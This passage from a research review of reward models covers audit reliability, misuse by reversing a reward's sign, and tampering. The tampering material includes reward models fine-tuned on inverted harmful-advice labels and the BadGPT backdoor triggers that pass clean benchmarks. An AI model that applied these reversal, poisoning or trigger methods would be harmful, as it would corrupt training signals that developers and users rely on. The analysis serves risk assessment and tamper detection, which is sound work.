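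The change was even larger in a test of everyday moral judgement from the ETHICS dataset. The prompt asked whether the following action was morally acceptable, and the software scored a description of an action as the assistant's reply, although the natural reply to that question is yes or no. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the 27 models, scored the acceptable action above the unacceptable one in 39.4% of pairs. An auditor who used only this prompt could have reported that the leading open reward model favours wrongdoing. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a morally acceptable action, the model got 99.6% of the same 954 pairs right.

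The higher figure is also limited evidence, because the new prompt specifies what the model should look for. The figure shows that the model can recognise acceptable behaviour when asked to, but not necessarily that it rewards such behaviour in an ordinary conversation. An auditor should therefore choose a prompt that resembles how people will use the policy.

The main results of this test had a second fault. Ghazaryan and Dönmez built the pairs by joining neighbouring items with opposite labels, and about half of the pairs combined two unrelated stories. Correcting this without changing the prompt lowered INF-ORM's accuracy from 48.1% to 39.4%, so the prompt was the main cause of its poor result.

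Gender audits are particularly sensitive to details such as prompt wording and batch size. WinoGender is a set of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as whether a technician is "he" or "she". Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model favoured the male version in 73% of pairs without an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, and in 61% with one. Across the five models, adding the instruction changed 9% to 32% of individual decisions. Changing only the batch size altered 2% to 20%, compared with at most 4.3% on StereoSet.

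Two tests of gender bias can also give different results for the same model. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. The two tests measure different things, since a model can treat "he" and "she" equally on average and still favour a sentence that fits a stereotype.

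The StereoSet results for gender, profession and race were the most robust to these checks, because they kept the same direction under both prompts wherever they clearly differed from neutral. Other auditors could likewise score every item with at least two prompts and two batch sizes, and report only the differences that hold across all of them.

### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (October 2025) examined whose opinions reward models favour. One advantage of surveying reward models is that they return a score for every option, whereas chatbots often refuse to answer or give an invalid reply.

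Elle took questions from American public opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, with answers from 60 demographic groups, and had seven public reward models score each possible answer. A softmax function turned the scores into percentages that add up to 100, as if the model were a population of respondents. For a question with N ordered answers, the match with a group of people was:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

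W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps respondents would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. A score of 1 means the two sets match perfectly. Elle averaged the score over all the questions.

The order of the groups was fairly similar from one reward model to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was much higher for income groups (0.91) than for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and least matched some religious groups and people with strong political views.

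These results depend on the scale of each model's scores, which has nothing to do with the survey. Suppose that 30% of people choose the first of three answers, 40% the second and 30% the third, and that a reward model scores the answers 1, 0 and 0. The softmax converts these scores to about 58%, 21% and 21%, which gives an alignment of 0.82. A model with scores of 10, 0 and 0 would have an alignment of 0.50, and one with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0 would have an alignment of 0.96. All three models give the first answer the highest score, but the one with the smallest scores looks the most representative because its percentages are nearly equal.

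Elle found that alignment depended more on the choice of reward model than on the demographic group. On a second dataset, PRISM, overall alignment ranged from 0.732 for PKU-Alignment's Beaver model to 0.930 for an OpenAssistant model. Differences in scale might account for much of that range, so it is weak evidence about which model better represents people.

The same problem may affect the order of the groups. A model whose percentages are nearly equal will match groups with divided opinions best and groups that mostly agree worst, whichever answers it favours. If several of the seven models behave this way, they will rank the groups similarly even if they favour different answers. This effect would also be consistent with the models' poor match with people at the political extremes. Repeating the analysis with all the scores on a common scale, or with a dummy model that scores every answer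 equally, would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect.

Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group as its answer. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the extra text. Adding text to the prompt therefore probably won't fix an unwanted leaning in a scalar reward model. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and the seven models are older than most models in the other audits.

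### Does a biased scorer produce a biased policy?

In these audits, researchers scored text with reward models but did not train any policies against them. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how the scores they measured interact with the starting model and the KL penalty during RLHF. In their 2026 study, they infer an effect on policies from the highest-scoring tokens, but this inference is indirect, though plausible.

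Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, the answer depends on the starting model and the strength of the penalty, β, as well as on the reward model. GRM-Llama3.2-3B scores "Freedom" at 3.27 and "Love" at 2.67, a margin of about 0.59. Suppose a language model answers "Love" 90% of the time and "Freedom" 1%. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by 1.8, and "Freedom" remains rare. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 380, and "Freedom" becomes roughly four times as likely as "Love".

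Elle argues that any two reward models that rank responses the same way will produce the same policy. This is too strong, because the policy also depends on the size of the margins between scores.

The lowest scores on the list might matter less than they seem to. No ordinary chatbot would answer "homosexuals" when asked for the greatest thing ever, so penalising that answer wouldn't change its behaviour. The penalty matters if it persists in a longer response, such as a paragraph on the history of marriage law, where a policy could raise its reward by leaving the word out. One-token searches don't test for this, but an auditor could do so by scoring pairs of full answers that differ only in whether they name the group.

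Best-of-N selection passes on a reward model's preferences more directly, because it always returns the highest-scoring answer. If two candidates differed only in a pronoun, Skywork's model would pick the male version about as often as it did on WinoGender. But real candidates differ in many other ways, and accuracy or relevance may easily outweigh a small preference for one pronoun.

Christian and colleagues also cite Murthy and others (2026), who tracked value trade-offs in language models through RLHF. Differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not disappear. This is evidence that inherited values can survive in a finished policy, but it does not show how much of the effect came through the reward model, because the policy also inherits values from its own base model.

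Christian and colleagues have published the reward models from their controlled runs, so a more direct experiment is now fairly easy to set up. A researcher could use the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions to choose among the same candidate answers, then count agency and communion words in the answers each version chose. This best-of-N selection would avoid the mismatch problem that Malik and colleagues found with PPO. If the chosen answers differed, the researcher could then train the same policy against each version to see whether the difference persists.

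### What outsiders can learn about unpublished reward models

When a company keeps its reward model private, outsiders have to infer what the model rewards from the chatbot's answers. Those answers also reflect pretraining, example answers written by people, and any instructions the company adds.

If the company publishes a language model both before and after this training, as Meta does with Llama, the implicit reward gives partial evidence of the reward model's values. It reflects every change between the two versions, so auditors can't attribute a change to the reward model alone. Christian and colleagues checked that their weighted score can detect a known change by training Gemma to favour ten words about authority and then recovering those words. That change is much simpler than those made by a full RLHF run.

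Probabilities from a single finished model are less informative than reward scores. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues asked several versions of Gemma for the greatest thing ever and found common words such as "The" and "A" near the top of many lists. "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked highly in the pretrained versions but not in the tuned ones. Adding the reward scores for the best and the worst thing had put taboo words at the bottom, but adding the log-probabilities did not. Subtracting one set of log-probabilities from the other worked better, and in newer and larger models the result began to resemble the contrast between love and despair in the reward models.

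If a service returns only text, outsiders have to estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. This can reveal a strong preference for "freedom" over "love" fairly quickly, but it is almost useless for words near the bottom of the list. To have a 95% chance of seeing a word that appears once in a million answers, someone would need about three million answers. Even then, they could not tell whether the reward model had penalised the word or the language model had never been likely to produce it.

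## Estimating how much misuse a release makes possible

An auditor with a reward model's weights can examine the answers it ranks lowest as well as those it ranks highest, and a developer can train a policy to produce either kind. A reward model that scores answers correctly gives bad ones low scores, so multiplying its output by −1 makes it reward them. Every open release therefore has some potential for misuse, and how much this matters depends on what people could already do without the release.

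### Reversing the reward

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a language model can give three answers to a request, one sound, one poor and one harmful, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A reward model scores them at 2, 0 and −3, and β is 1. Training on the reward r multiplies each probability by e^r and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training on the negative of the reward multiplies by e^−r instead, so the probability of the harmful answer becomes:

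$$\frac{0.01\,e^{3}}{0.90\,e^{-2} + 0.09 + 0.01\,e^{3}} = \frac{0.201}{0.413} \approx 0.49$$

| Answer | Reward | Base model | After training on the reward | After training on its negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 90% | 98.7% | 29.5% |
| Poor | 0 | 9% | 1.3% | 21.8% |
| Harmful | −3 | 1% | 0.007% | 48.7% |

The result is sensitive to β. The reversed policy would give the harmful answer only 10% of the time at β = 2, and 97% of the time at β = 0.5. It also has to move much further from the base model (1.8 nats, compared with less than 0.1), because the base model rarely gives the answer that the reversed reward favours.

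Real training differs from this example in ways that mostly make reversal less effective. A real policy can produce far more than three answers, and the lowest-scoring ones may be nonsense. When Christian and colleagues scored every one-word answer, fragments of code were among the lowest-scoring for one reward model. A policy that overoptimises a reversed reward could end up writing similar text. A single score also combines different faults, so an answer may score low because it is rude, wrong or off topic, and a policy trained to get low scores may become useless rather than dangerous.

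The example also assumes that the base model can already produce the harmful answer, as it does 1% of the time before training. This is the forum essay's point that capability comes from pretraining. A reversed reward won't supply working instructions that the base model can't produce. The reward model may also be unnecessary for getting answers that the base model does produce. In the example, 69 answers sampled before reinforcement learning have an even chance of including a harmful one, and a person who recognises it doesn't need a scorer, whereas reinforcement learning takes processors, skill and often several failed runs.

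### An accident in 2019 and a demonstration in 2022

OpenAI researchers once introduced a bug that flipped the sign of a reward while they were reorganising their code. They were training GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices.

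The bug flipped the sign of the whole training signal and also of the KL penalty within it. The two changes cancelled out for the penalty, so the policy sought low rewards while still writing natural English, as in the formula above. Flipping only the whole signal would normally produce gibberish, because the penalty would become a bonus for moving away from natural language. The researchers had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt the production line.

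This is good evidence that a reversed reward can produce fluent and thoroughly bad text. But it is one anecdote about a small model, reported without figures, and the result depended on raters being instructed to give one kind of text especially low scores.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug discovery company, deliberately reversed the toxicity score in its software after the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory invited it to speak about how others might misuse its technology. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which Ekins and three co-authors published in 2022, describes the experiment. The software proposes new molecules, normally rewarding predicted activity against a disease and penalising predicted toxicity. The team made it reward both. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold,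 including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software but did not show how toxic its proposals were. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* nevertheless calls the experiment a "wake-up call". In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) replies that the world already has more than enough chemical weapons.

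The paper gives that reply some support. The team trained its models on a public database, and its software resembled open-source tools, so a determined person might have managed without the company's version. The comparison with language models is also loose. Reversing a toxicity model leads towards poisons because the model predicts a physical property, whereas a reward model predicts what annotators prefer, so reversing it leads towards whatever they disliked.

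### Beaver's separate scores for help and harm

PKU-Alignment's Beaver release comes closer to the drug discovery case because one of its networks measures harm directly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. Separating the judgements raised agreement between annotators from about 62% to 69% for helpfulness and to 67% for safety.

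They trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. For the cost model, they added the safety labels to the usual loss. If C is the cost, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, the loss for a pair is:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C_{\text{worse}} - C_{\text{better}}\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_{\text{worse}}\,C_{\text{worse}}\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_{\text{better}}\,C_{\text{better}}\big)$$

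"Worse" here means more harmful. The last two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. A cost of zero is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas an ordinary reward model has no fixed zero. The model card lists a cost of −10.75 for a friendly greeting, which is well within the safe range.

During reinforcement learning, the policy maximised the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rose when the average cost was too high and fell when it was acceptable. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Other researchers have since benefited from the release. For example, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used both public networks to train and evaluate safer language models.

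Separating the helpfulness and cost models also makes misuse easier to target. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Training with the helpfulness model alone could therefore reward compliance with such requests, even without reversing its sign. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper on the project's data, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. Reversing the helpfulness model would thus mainly produce bad answers, while reversing the cost model and keeping the helpfulness model could favour answers that are both competent and harmful.

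It is unclear how well this would work. In the first round, the cost model put 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74% of pairs correctly. It is therefore better at recognising harmful text than at judging which of two harmful texts is worse, and someone trying to make harmful answers more effective would need the second ability.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor could train a language model with "reversed objectives", and they strongly discourage it. Their warning covers the dataset, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but not the weights. PKU-Alignment's card for the cost model has a non-commercial licence and a sentence about making the Beaver model safer, but no warning about misuse.

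Other developers have considered the question even less. Two papers on training reward models respond to a standard checklist question about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) answers, "Our models have no such potential for misuse", and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) answers that it poses no such risks. Two papers are too few to establish a norm. The risk may well be low, but low risk is different from no potential for misuse, and neither answer gives a reason.

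### Calculating marginal risk

A better answer would estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow:

$$\text{marginal harm} = (\text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{damage})_{\text{with}} - (\text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{damage})_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose that 200 people try to train a harmful chatbot, and that a public reward model raises their success rate from 30% to 31%. The release adds only two harmful chatbots, because 60 people would have succeeded without it. If all 62 who succeeded used the reward model, counting every case in which it was used would overstate the release's effect by 60. The number of attempts may also change. If easier tools led another 50 people to try, with the same 31% success rate, the expected total would rise to 77.5, of which 17.5 would be due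 to the release.

Nobody has real numbers to put into this formula, but a publisher can still work through its parts in order.

**Who the misuser is.** *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides potential misusers in chemistry into ordinary laypeople, committed individuals or small groups with some knowledge and equipment, and states or similar organisations. The middle group includes Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The same division is useful for reward models:

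| Misuser | What they probably have already | What a public reward model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Chatbots and altered models that others have shared | Almost nothing directly, because using a reward model takes programming and training |
| Skilled individual or small group | Open language models, rented processors, some ability to collect labels | The labels and the training run, which they would otherwise have to provide |
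| State or large organisation | Its own experts, data and models | Some saved time |

Most of the risk probably comes from the middle row. Laypeople could still benefit if a skilled person trained a harmful policy and shared it.

People who might misuse a released reward model already have access to ideas as well as software. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that current language models could turn harmless published research into technically plausible proposals for misuse, across many fields. A publisher therefore can't assume that nobody will think of reversing a reward model's score. The paper also concludes that people still have to judge how feasible and severe the proposals are, so plausible proposals shouldn't count as working ones.

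The list should also cover combinations of tools. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked language models for programs that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a strong commercial model, never succeeded, and such models nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded at most about 3% of the time. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, they succeeded 43% of the time.

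Jones and colleagues conclude that testing one model at a time misses part of the risk. A reward model that is harmless alone might become useful for misuse when combined with a capable policy, so publishers should consider the policies available now and reassess the risk when better ones appear. But if people can already combine models for the same misuse without a reward model, releasing one adds less risk.

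A fair estimate of how much misuse a released reward model adds compares it with the best available substitute, because people who can't get one tool for misuse will use another.

### Substitutes for a public reward model

Jones and colleagues note that further training can undo the refusal training of open language models. This is simpler than reinforcement learning with a reversed reward, so an ordinary reward model probably adds very little for someone who wants a chatbot that will answer harmful requests.

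Another substitute is a general language model used as a judge. Jones and colleagues had to know whether each program worked and whether it contained the flaw. Hiring experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, so they had GPT-4 make both judgements. GPT-4 needed only a prompt to grade harmful work, which is the task a misuser might want a scorer for.

Some evidence suggests that such judges agree with people about harm. Dai and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human raters compare their final model with the one they started from. Based on the resulting Elo scores, the new model's expected win rate on harmlessness is about 82% according to GPT-4 and 80% according to people. On helpfulness, it is 80% according to GPT-4 and 89% according to people. These averages do not show how often GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on individual responses. GPT-4's accuracy at grading flawed programs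 is less certain because no experts checked the full set.

A commercial judge may refuse some requests, and its provider may notice a suspicious pattern. An open model used as a judge on the misuser's own computer avoids both problems, but it is slower than a scalar reward model. That matters in a training run that has to score millions of responses, but much less when someone only wants to pick the best of a few dozen.

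Anyone with the published versions of a language model from before and after preference training can also compute an implicit reward and reverse it. *FlipGuard* (2024), a method for preventing alignment training from making individual answers worse, uses an explicit reward with one training algorithm and an implicit reward with another. But tests by Lambert and colleagues showed that an implicit reward may be a poor substitute for an explicit one.

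Finally, a misuser can train a new reward model. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to teach GPT-2 a writing style, and people then preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The training takes modest computation, so a small group could do this for a simple style or attitude. It is much harder if the labels have to come from experts or experiments.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains one model to find low-reward outputs so that another can learn to avoid them. The paper acknowledges that the first model is, in a sense, trained to be harmful, but argues that this creates no new risk in general, since reinforcement learning on the negated reward does something similar. This argument from substitutes is reasonable for a new algorithm but weaker for a new reward model, because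 it assumes that the misuser already has a suitable reward to negate.

### Persuasion and hazardous technical work

Specialised scorers are harder to replace, and the best measurements of what such a scorer can add come from research on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a language model that tried to persuade them. The effect is the percentage-point difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

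The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the scorer picked one. This is best-of-N selection with a reward model for persuasion. They also tested other ways to make the language models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
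|---|---|
| Scorer added to two open Llama models | 2.32 |
| The same Llama models trained to imitate successful conversations | 0.26, not distinguishable from zero |
| Scorer added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.50 |

The gain mattered most for the smallest open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Imitating successful examples did almost nothing for the same models, so examples aren't always a good substitute for a scorer. Examples may be enough to make a model willing to do a task, while a scorer helps it do the task well, but one experiment on one subject can't establish this as a general rule.

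A better prompt achieved about as much as the scorer and cost nothing. But the two gains probably at least partly add up, because the scorer chose among replies to the same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues consider their result a lower limit, since replies to different prompts would have given the scorer a more varied set to choose from. They suggest that the gain was smaller for commercial models because those models' replies resembled one another.

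The scorer also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points on the open models. Someone misusing the scorer might not mind, but people talking to the resulting chatbot would receive more false information as well as more persuasive arguments.

More recent results suggest that the scorer matters less to someone with a strong language model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a prompt telling the language model to provide information was enough for it to beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points. The laypeople's own effect was 4.7 points. Both open models in the earlier experiment date from 2024, so newer ones may also gain less from the scorer.

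No one released this scorer as an open reward model, and ordinary public reward models are poor replacements because they predict which answer annotators prefer, and people may like a reply that doesn't change their opinion. The scorer depended on scarce data from more than 50,000 conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after. If someone published weights trained on such data, others could benefit without running the experiment. It is still unclear how much that would change elections or public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people outside a paid survey may not want long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot.

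In hazardous technical work, a scorer is more useful to a misuser when answers are hard to check by other means. Programs are easy to check by running them. A proposal in chemistry or biology may take months to test, with expensive equipment and some danger to the tester. A reward model that captured experts' judgement of which proposals would work could save much of that effort. General-purpose reward models rarely contain such knowledge, since their training pairs come mainly from chat, mathematics, coding and safety.

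*CyberDualEval* (2026) tests language models' potential for misuse in computer security. It has 430 tasks, each with three phases from analysing a weakness to exploiting it, and scores how much a response reduces the effort still needed for unauthorised misuse. With this score, a publisher could measure the same policy with and without the reward model's help and report the difference. Similar measures for other fields would let publishers compare a specialised scorer with a general judge.

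### Text written to please a public scorer

People can also misuse a public reward model without training anything. A commenter on *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* compared this with search engine optimisation and worried about people who want language models to repeat their ideas. The worry is plausible because developers use reward models to filter training data. An author who knew which reward model a developer used could write 100 versions of a misleading article, score them all privately and publish the highest-scoring one.

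Keeping that reward model private would not entirely prevent this, because the author could practise on another one. Suppose that scores are normally distributed. The best of 100 versions then scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on the model that the author used. On a different model, the expected gain is 2.5 multiplied by the correlation between the two models' scores. Christian and colleagues found an average Kendall's τ of 0.55 between public reward models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 for normally distributed scores:

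$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi \times 0.55}{2}\right) \approx 0.76, \qquad 2.5 \times 0.76 \approx 1.9$$

By this estimate, the author would gain 1.9 standard deviations with a substitute and 2.5 with the real model, so publishing the real one adds 0.6. The figure for τ comes from rankings of short names and concepts, and agreement on whole articles could be higher or lower. With the weights, the author could also use a gradient search to raise the score further, but such searches tend to produce garbled text that people or simple filters would probably notice.

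The calculation also shows a limit of a proposal in the comments below the essay to publish one reward model for training and keep another hidden for testing. If the two models share a base model or preference data, their scores will be highly correlated, and text that one scores too highly will often be scored too highly by the other. A hidden model built from a different base model and different preference data would be more useful. Developers could then look for texts that score far better on the public model than on the hidden one, and have people read them before adding them to the training data.

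### Measuring the added effect

No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much a public reward model helps a misuser compared with the best substitute, or to document anyone using one to train a harmful policy outside an experiment. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a person who trains a harmful chatbot in private has no reason to report it, and the chatbot's answers may not reveal which reward model shaped them.

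*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows that further training on harmful preferences from one subject can invert a leading reward model's preferences on other subjects too, and more completely than the same training does in the underlying language model. This matters to anyone who might download an altered copy from someone else. But it provides little information about marginal risk, because a misuser who has the weights can reverse the score by changing its sign.

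A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take one open language model and try to instil an unwanted behaviour with a prompt, with examples, with a general model as judge, and with a reversed public reward model. Each method would get the same budget for computing and labels, and human raters would score the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The behaviour could be a harmless one that the reward model penalises, such as rudeness or padding, so that the experiment wouldn't have to create a dangerous chatbot. The marginal effect is the reward model's lead over the best of the other three methods. A lead close to zero for general-purpose reward models would be some evidence for the checklist answers. If the lead were as large as the scorer's lead over imitation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, publishers would have to take reversal more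 seriously.

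## Checking a downloaded reward model for tampering

Unlike someone who reverses a reward model for their own use, a developer who downloads an altered copy may not know about the change and may train a policy on its scores in good faith. An attacker could publish an "improved" version of a well-known model, take over the account that hosts it, or slip bad labels into preference data that an honest developer then uses. The tampering could also affect people who never download the model, because developers use reward models to label data for other reward models, as Skywork did with ArmoRM.

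There seems to be no documented case of tampering with a reward model outside an experiment. The experiments suggest that tampering would take little data and that a benchmark score might not reveal it.

### A thousand pairs of bad advice

Dhruv Puri and Nikhil Prakash of Northeastern University ran the most direct test in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026). They took two of Skywork's second-generation reward models, one built from Llama 3.1 8B and one from Qwen3-8B, and trained each a little further on 1,000 preference pairs about either medicine or personal finance. They reversed the labels so that the harmful answer counted as preferred.

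The harmful answers were plausible. In one pair, a 27-year-old with $11,000 of credit card debt at 22% interest has just started a job where the employer matches pension contributions up to 6% of salary. The sound answer is to contribute enough to get the full match, then pay off the card. The harmful answer is to skip the match for now, because the interest supposedly costs more in a month than the match brings in a year. In fact the interest is about $200 a month, and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year.

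Puri and Prakash tested the results on 799 pairs written by a different language model, covering medicine, finance and six other subjects. They also tested them on 800 pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the assistant would do as ruler of the world. The table gives the results for the Llama-based model. Its first three rows show the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher.

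| | Untouched | Medical pairs | Financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, all eight subjects | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Advice on relationships only | 0% | 55% | 90% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| RewardBench 2, overall score | 83.8 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 96.3 | 85.3 | 89.8 |

The paper also gives an overall rate of 95.5% for the financial model, but its figures for the eight subjects average 97.6%. The Qwen-based model changed about as much, preferring harmful advice in 91.5% of pairs after the medical training and 95.7% after the financial training.

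Both altered Llama-based models still scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the untouched Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. Someone who saw only the overall score would take them for good reward models. The tampering is easier to see in the Safety scores. A score of 96.3% on 450 items has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a fall of 11 points is far too large to be noise. But a user can detect a fall only if they have the original model's score.

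The altered models seem to have learned to prefer confident bad advice, which RewardBench 2 barely tests. They had not learned to prefer every kind of harm, since they still got most of the Safety items right, and the medical model's results on the open-ended questions ranged from 69% for a question about a husband to 0% for one about historical figures.

### The politeness control

Any narrow training might disturb a reward model. To test this, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. This copy preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the advice pairs and 0.1% of the open-ended ones. Most of the effect in the altered models therefore comes from the reversed labels.

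The control did not fully isolate politeness, because its polite answers were also 29% longer than the others, hedged more and tended to be less specific. The harmful answers in the advice test also hedged more than the sound ones, so a copy that had learned to reward hedging would sometimes choose them. When Puri and Prakash trained all the weights instead of a small set of additional ones, the control's rate rose to 19.4% and the medical model's to 92.6%.

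### Are reward models easier to corrupt than language models?

Puri and Prakash used the same pairs to train the two language models from which Skywork built its reward models. After DPO, the Llama model favoured the harmful answer in 67 to 71% of the advice pairs, up from 25%. When it was trained only to imitate the harmful answers, the rate was 54 to 56%. For the Qwen model, DPO raised the rate only from 22.5% to about 30%. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to preference inversion than language models.

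The figures for the reward models and the language models measure different things. A reward model prefers the answer it scores higher. For the language models, Puri and Prakash compared the average log-probability per token of the two answers, which also depends on how ordinary the wording is. This is probably why even the untouched Llama model "preferred" a quarter of the harmful answers. The implicit reward, which removes the starting model's probabilities, would have been closer to what DPO trains, but the paper doesn't report it.

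They also had the language models write their own answers to the open-ended questions. The models trained with DPO gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, while those trained by imitation gave them between 1.2% and 8% of the time. It may therefore be easier to change how a model ranks two supplied answers than to change what it writes, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on the ranking. But these results don't establish that a scalar head makes a network more fragile.

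### Compression, then rotation

Puri and Prakash also looked for the cause inside the network. A scalar reward model computes its score from two lists of numbers, the internal state at the last token, h, and the weights of the scalar head, w. Geometrically, each list is an arrow, and the score depends on their lengths and the angle α between them:

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

An angle below 90° gives a positive score and an angle above 90° gives a negative one. Multiplying out the paper's averages for the Llama-based model gives:

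| | Angle for sound answers | Angle for harmful answers | Score of sound answers | Score of harmful answers | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 | 37.1 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| Medical pairs | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |

The margin is the score of the sound answer minus that of the harmful one. In both trained copies, the two kinds of answer ended up at almost the same angle, close to 90°. Puri and Prakash call this compression, and they treat it as a side effect of narrow training because it happened whether the training data was harmful or merely polite. The second change, which happened only with the reversed labels, is a rotation of about one degree that puts harmful answers on the positive side of sound ones. The lengths of the vectors barely changed, and the scalar head turned by less than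 half a degree.

Compression came before inversion. After 10 of the 63 training steps on medical pairs, compression had closed about 70% of the gap between the two angles, but the model still preferred the sound answer in 92% of pairs. The paper doesn't show that compression makes inversion possible by leaving so little to reverse. The Llama language models are a partial counterexample, since DPO reversed many of their preferences while the angle between sound and harmful answers grew from 19° to more than 50°. Puri and Prakash suggest repeating the training with a penalty that keeps the margins large, to see whether the preferences still invert.

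### From an altered scorer to a harmful policy

All of this evidence comes from two reward models from one laboratory. Almost every setting had only one training run, and language models wrote both the training and the test pairs. The largest gap is that Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against an altered model. They describe the risk to people who download one as "inferred rather than demonstrated".

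The closest evidence that a tampered reward model could harm a policy trained with it comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models with graders that rewarded wrong answers in narrow subjects. The models became misaligned in many other areas, though less so if they had earlier safety training. The graders were not trained reward models, so the result makes such harm plausible but does not measure how much an altered Skywork model would cause.

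Compressing the rewards might limit the damage. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty and β = 1, a margin of 2.6 in favour of the harmful answer multiplies its odds by about 14, so an answer that starts with a probability of 0.1% would rise to only about 1.4%. But β is often much smaller, which makes the increase larger, and some training algorithms rescale the rewards within each group of answers, which cancels the compression and leaves the harmful answer ranked higher.

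### Planted triggers

Earlier research concentrated on triggers, which are words or phrases that switch on bad behaviour in a model that otherwise looks normal. In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered a tenth of the training data for a small reward model that judged film reviews. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.5%, against 92.7% without the alteration, but it gave the attacker's preferred verdict 97% of the time when the trigger was present. They then used the reward model to train GPT-2, which responded to the trigger 98% of the time. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) likewise describes reward models that judge clean pairs correctly and triggered ones wrongly, so a test that uses only clean pairs can miss the fault completely.

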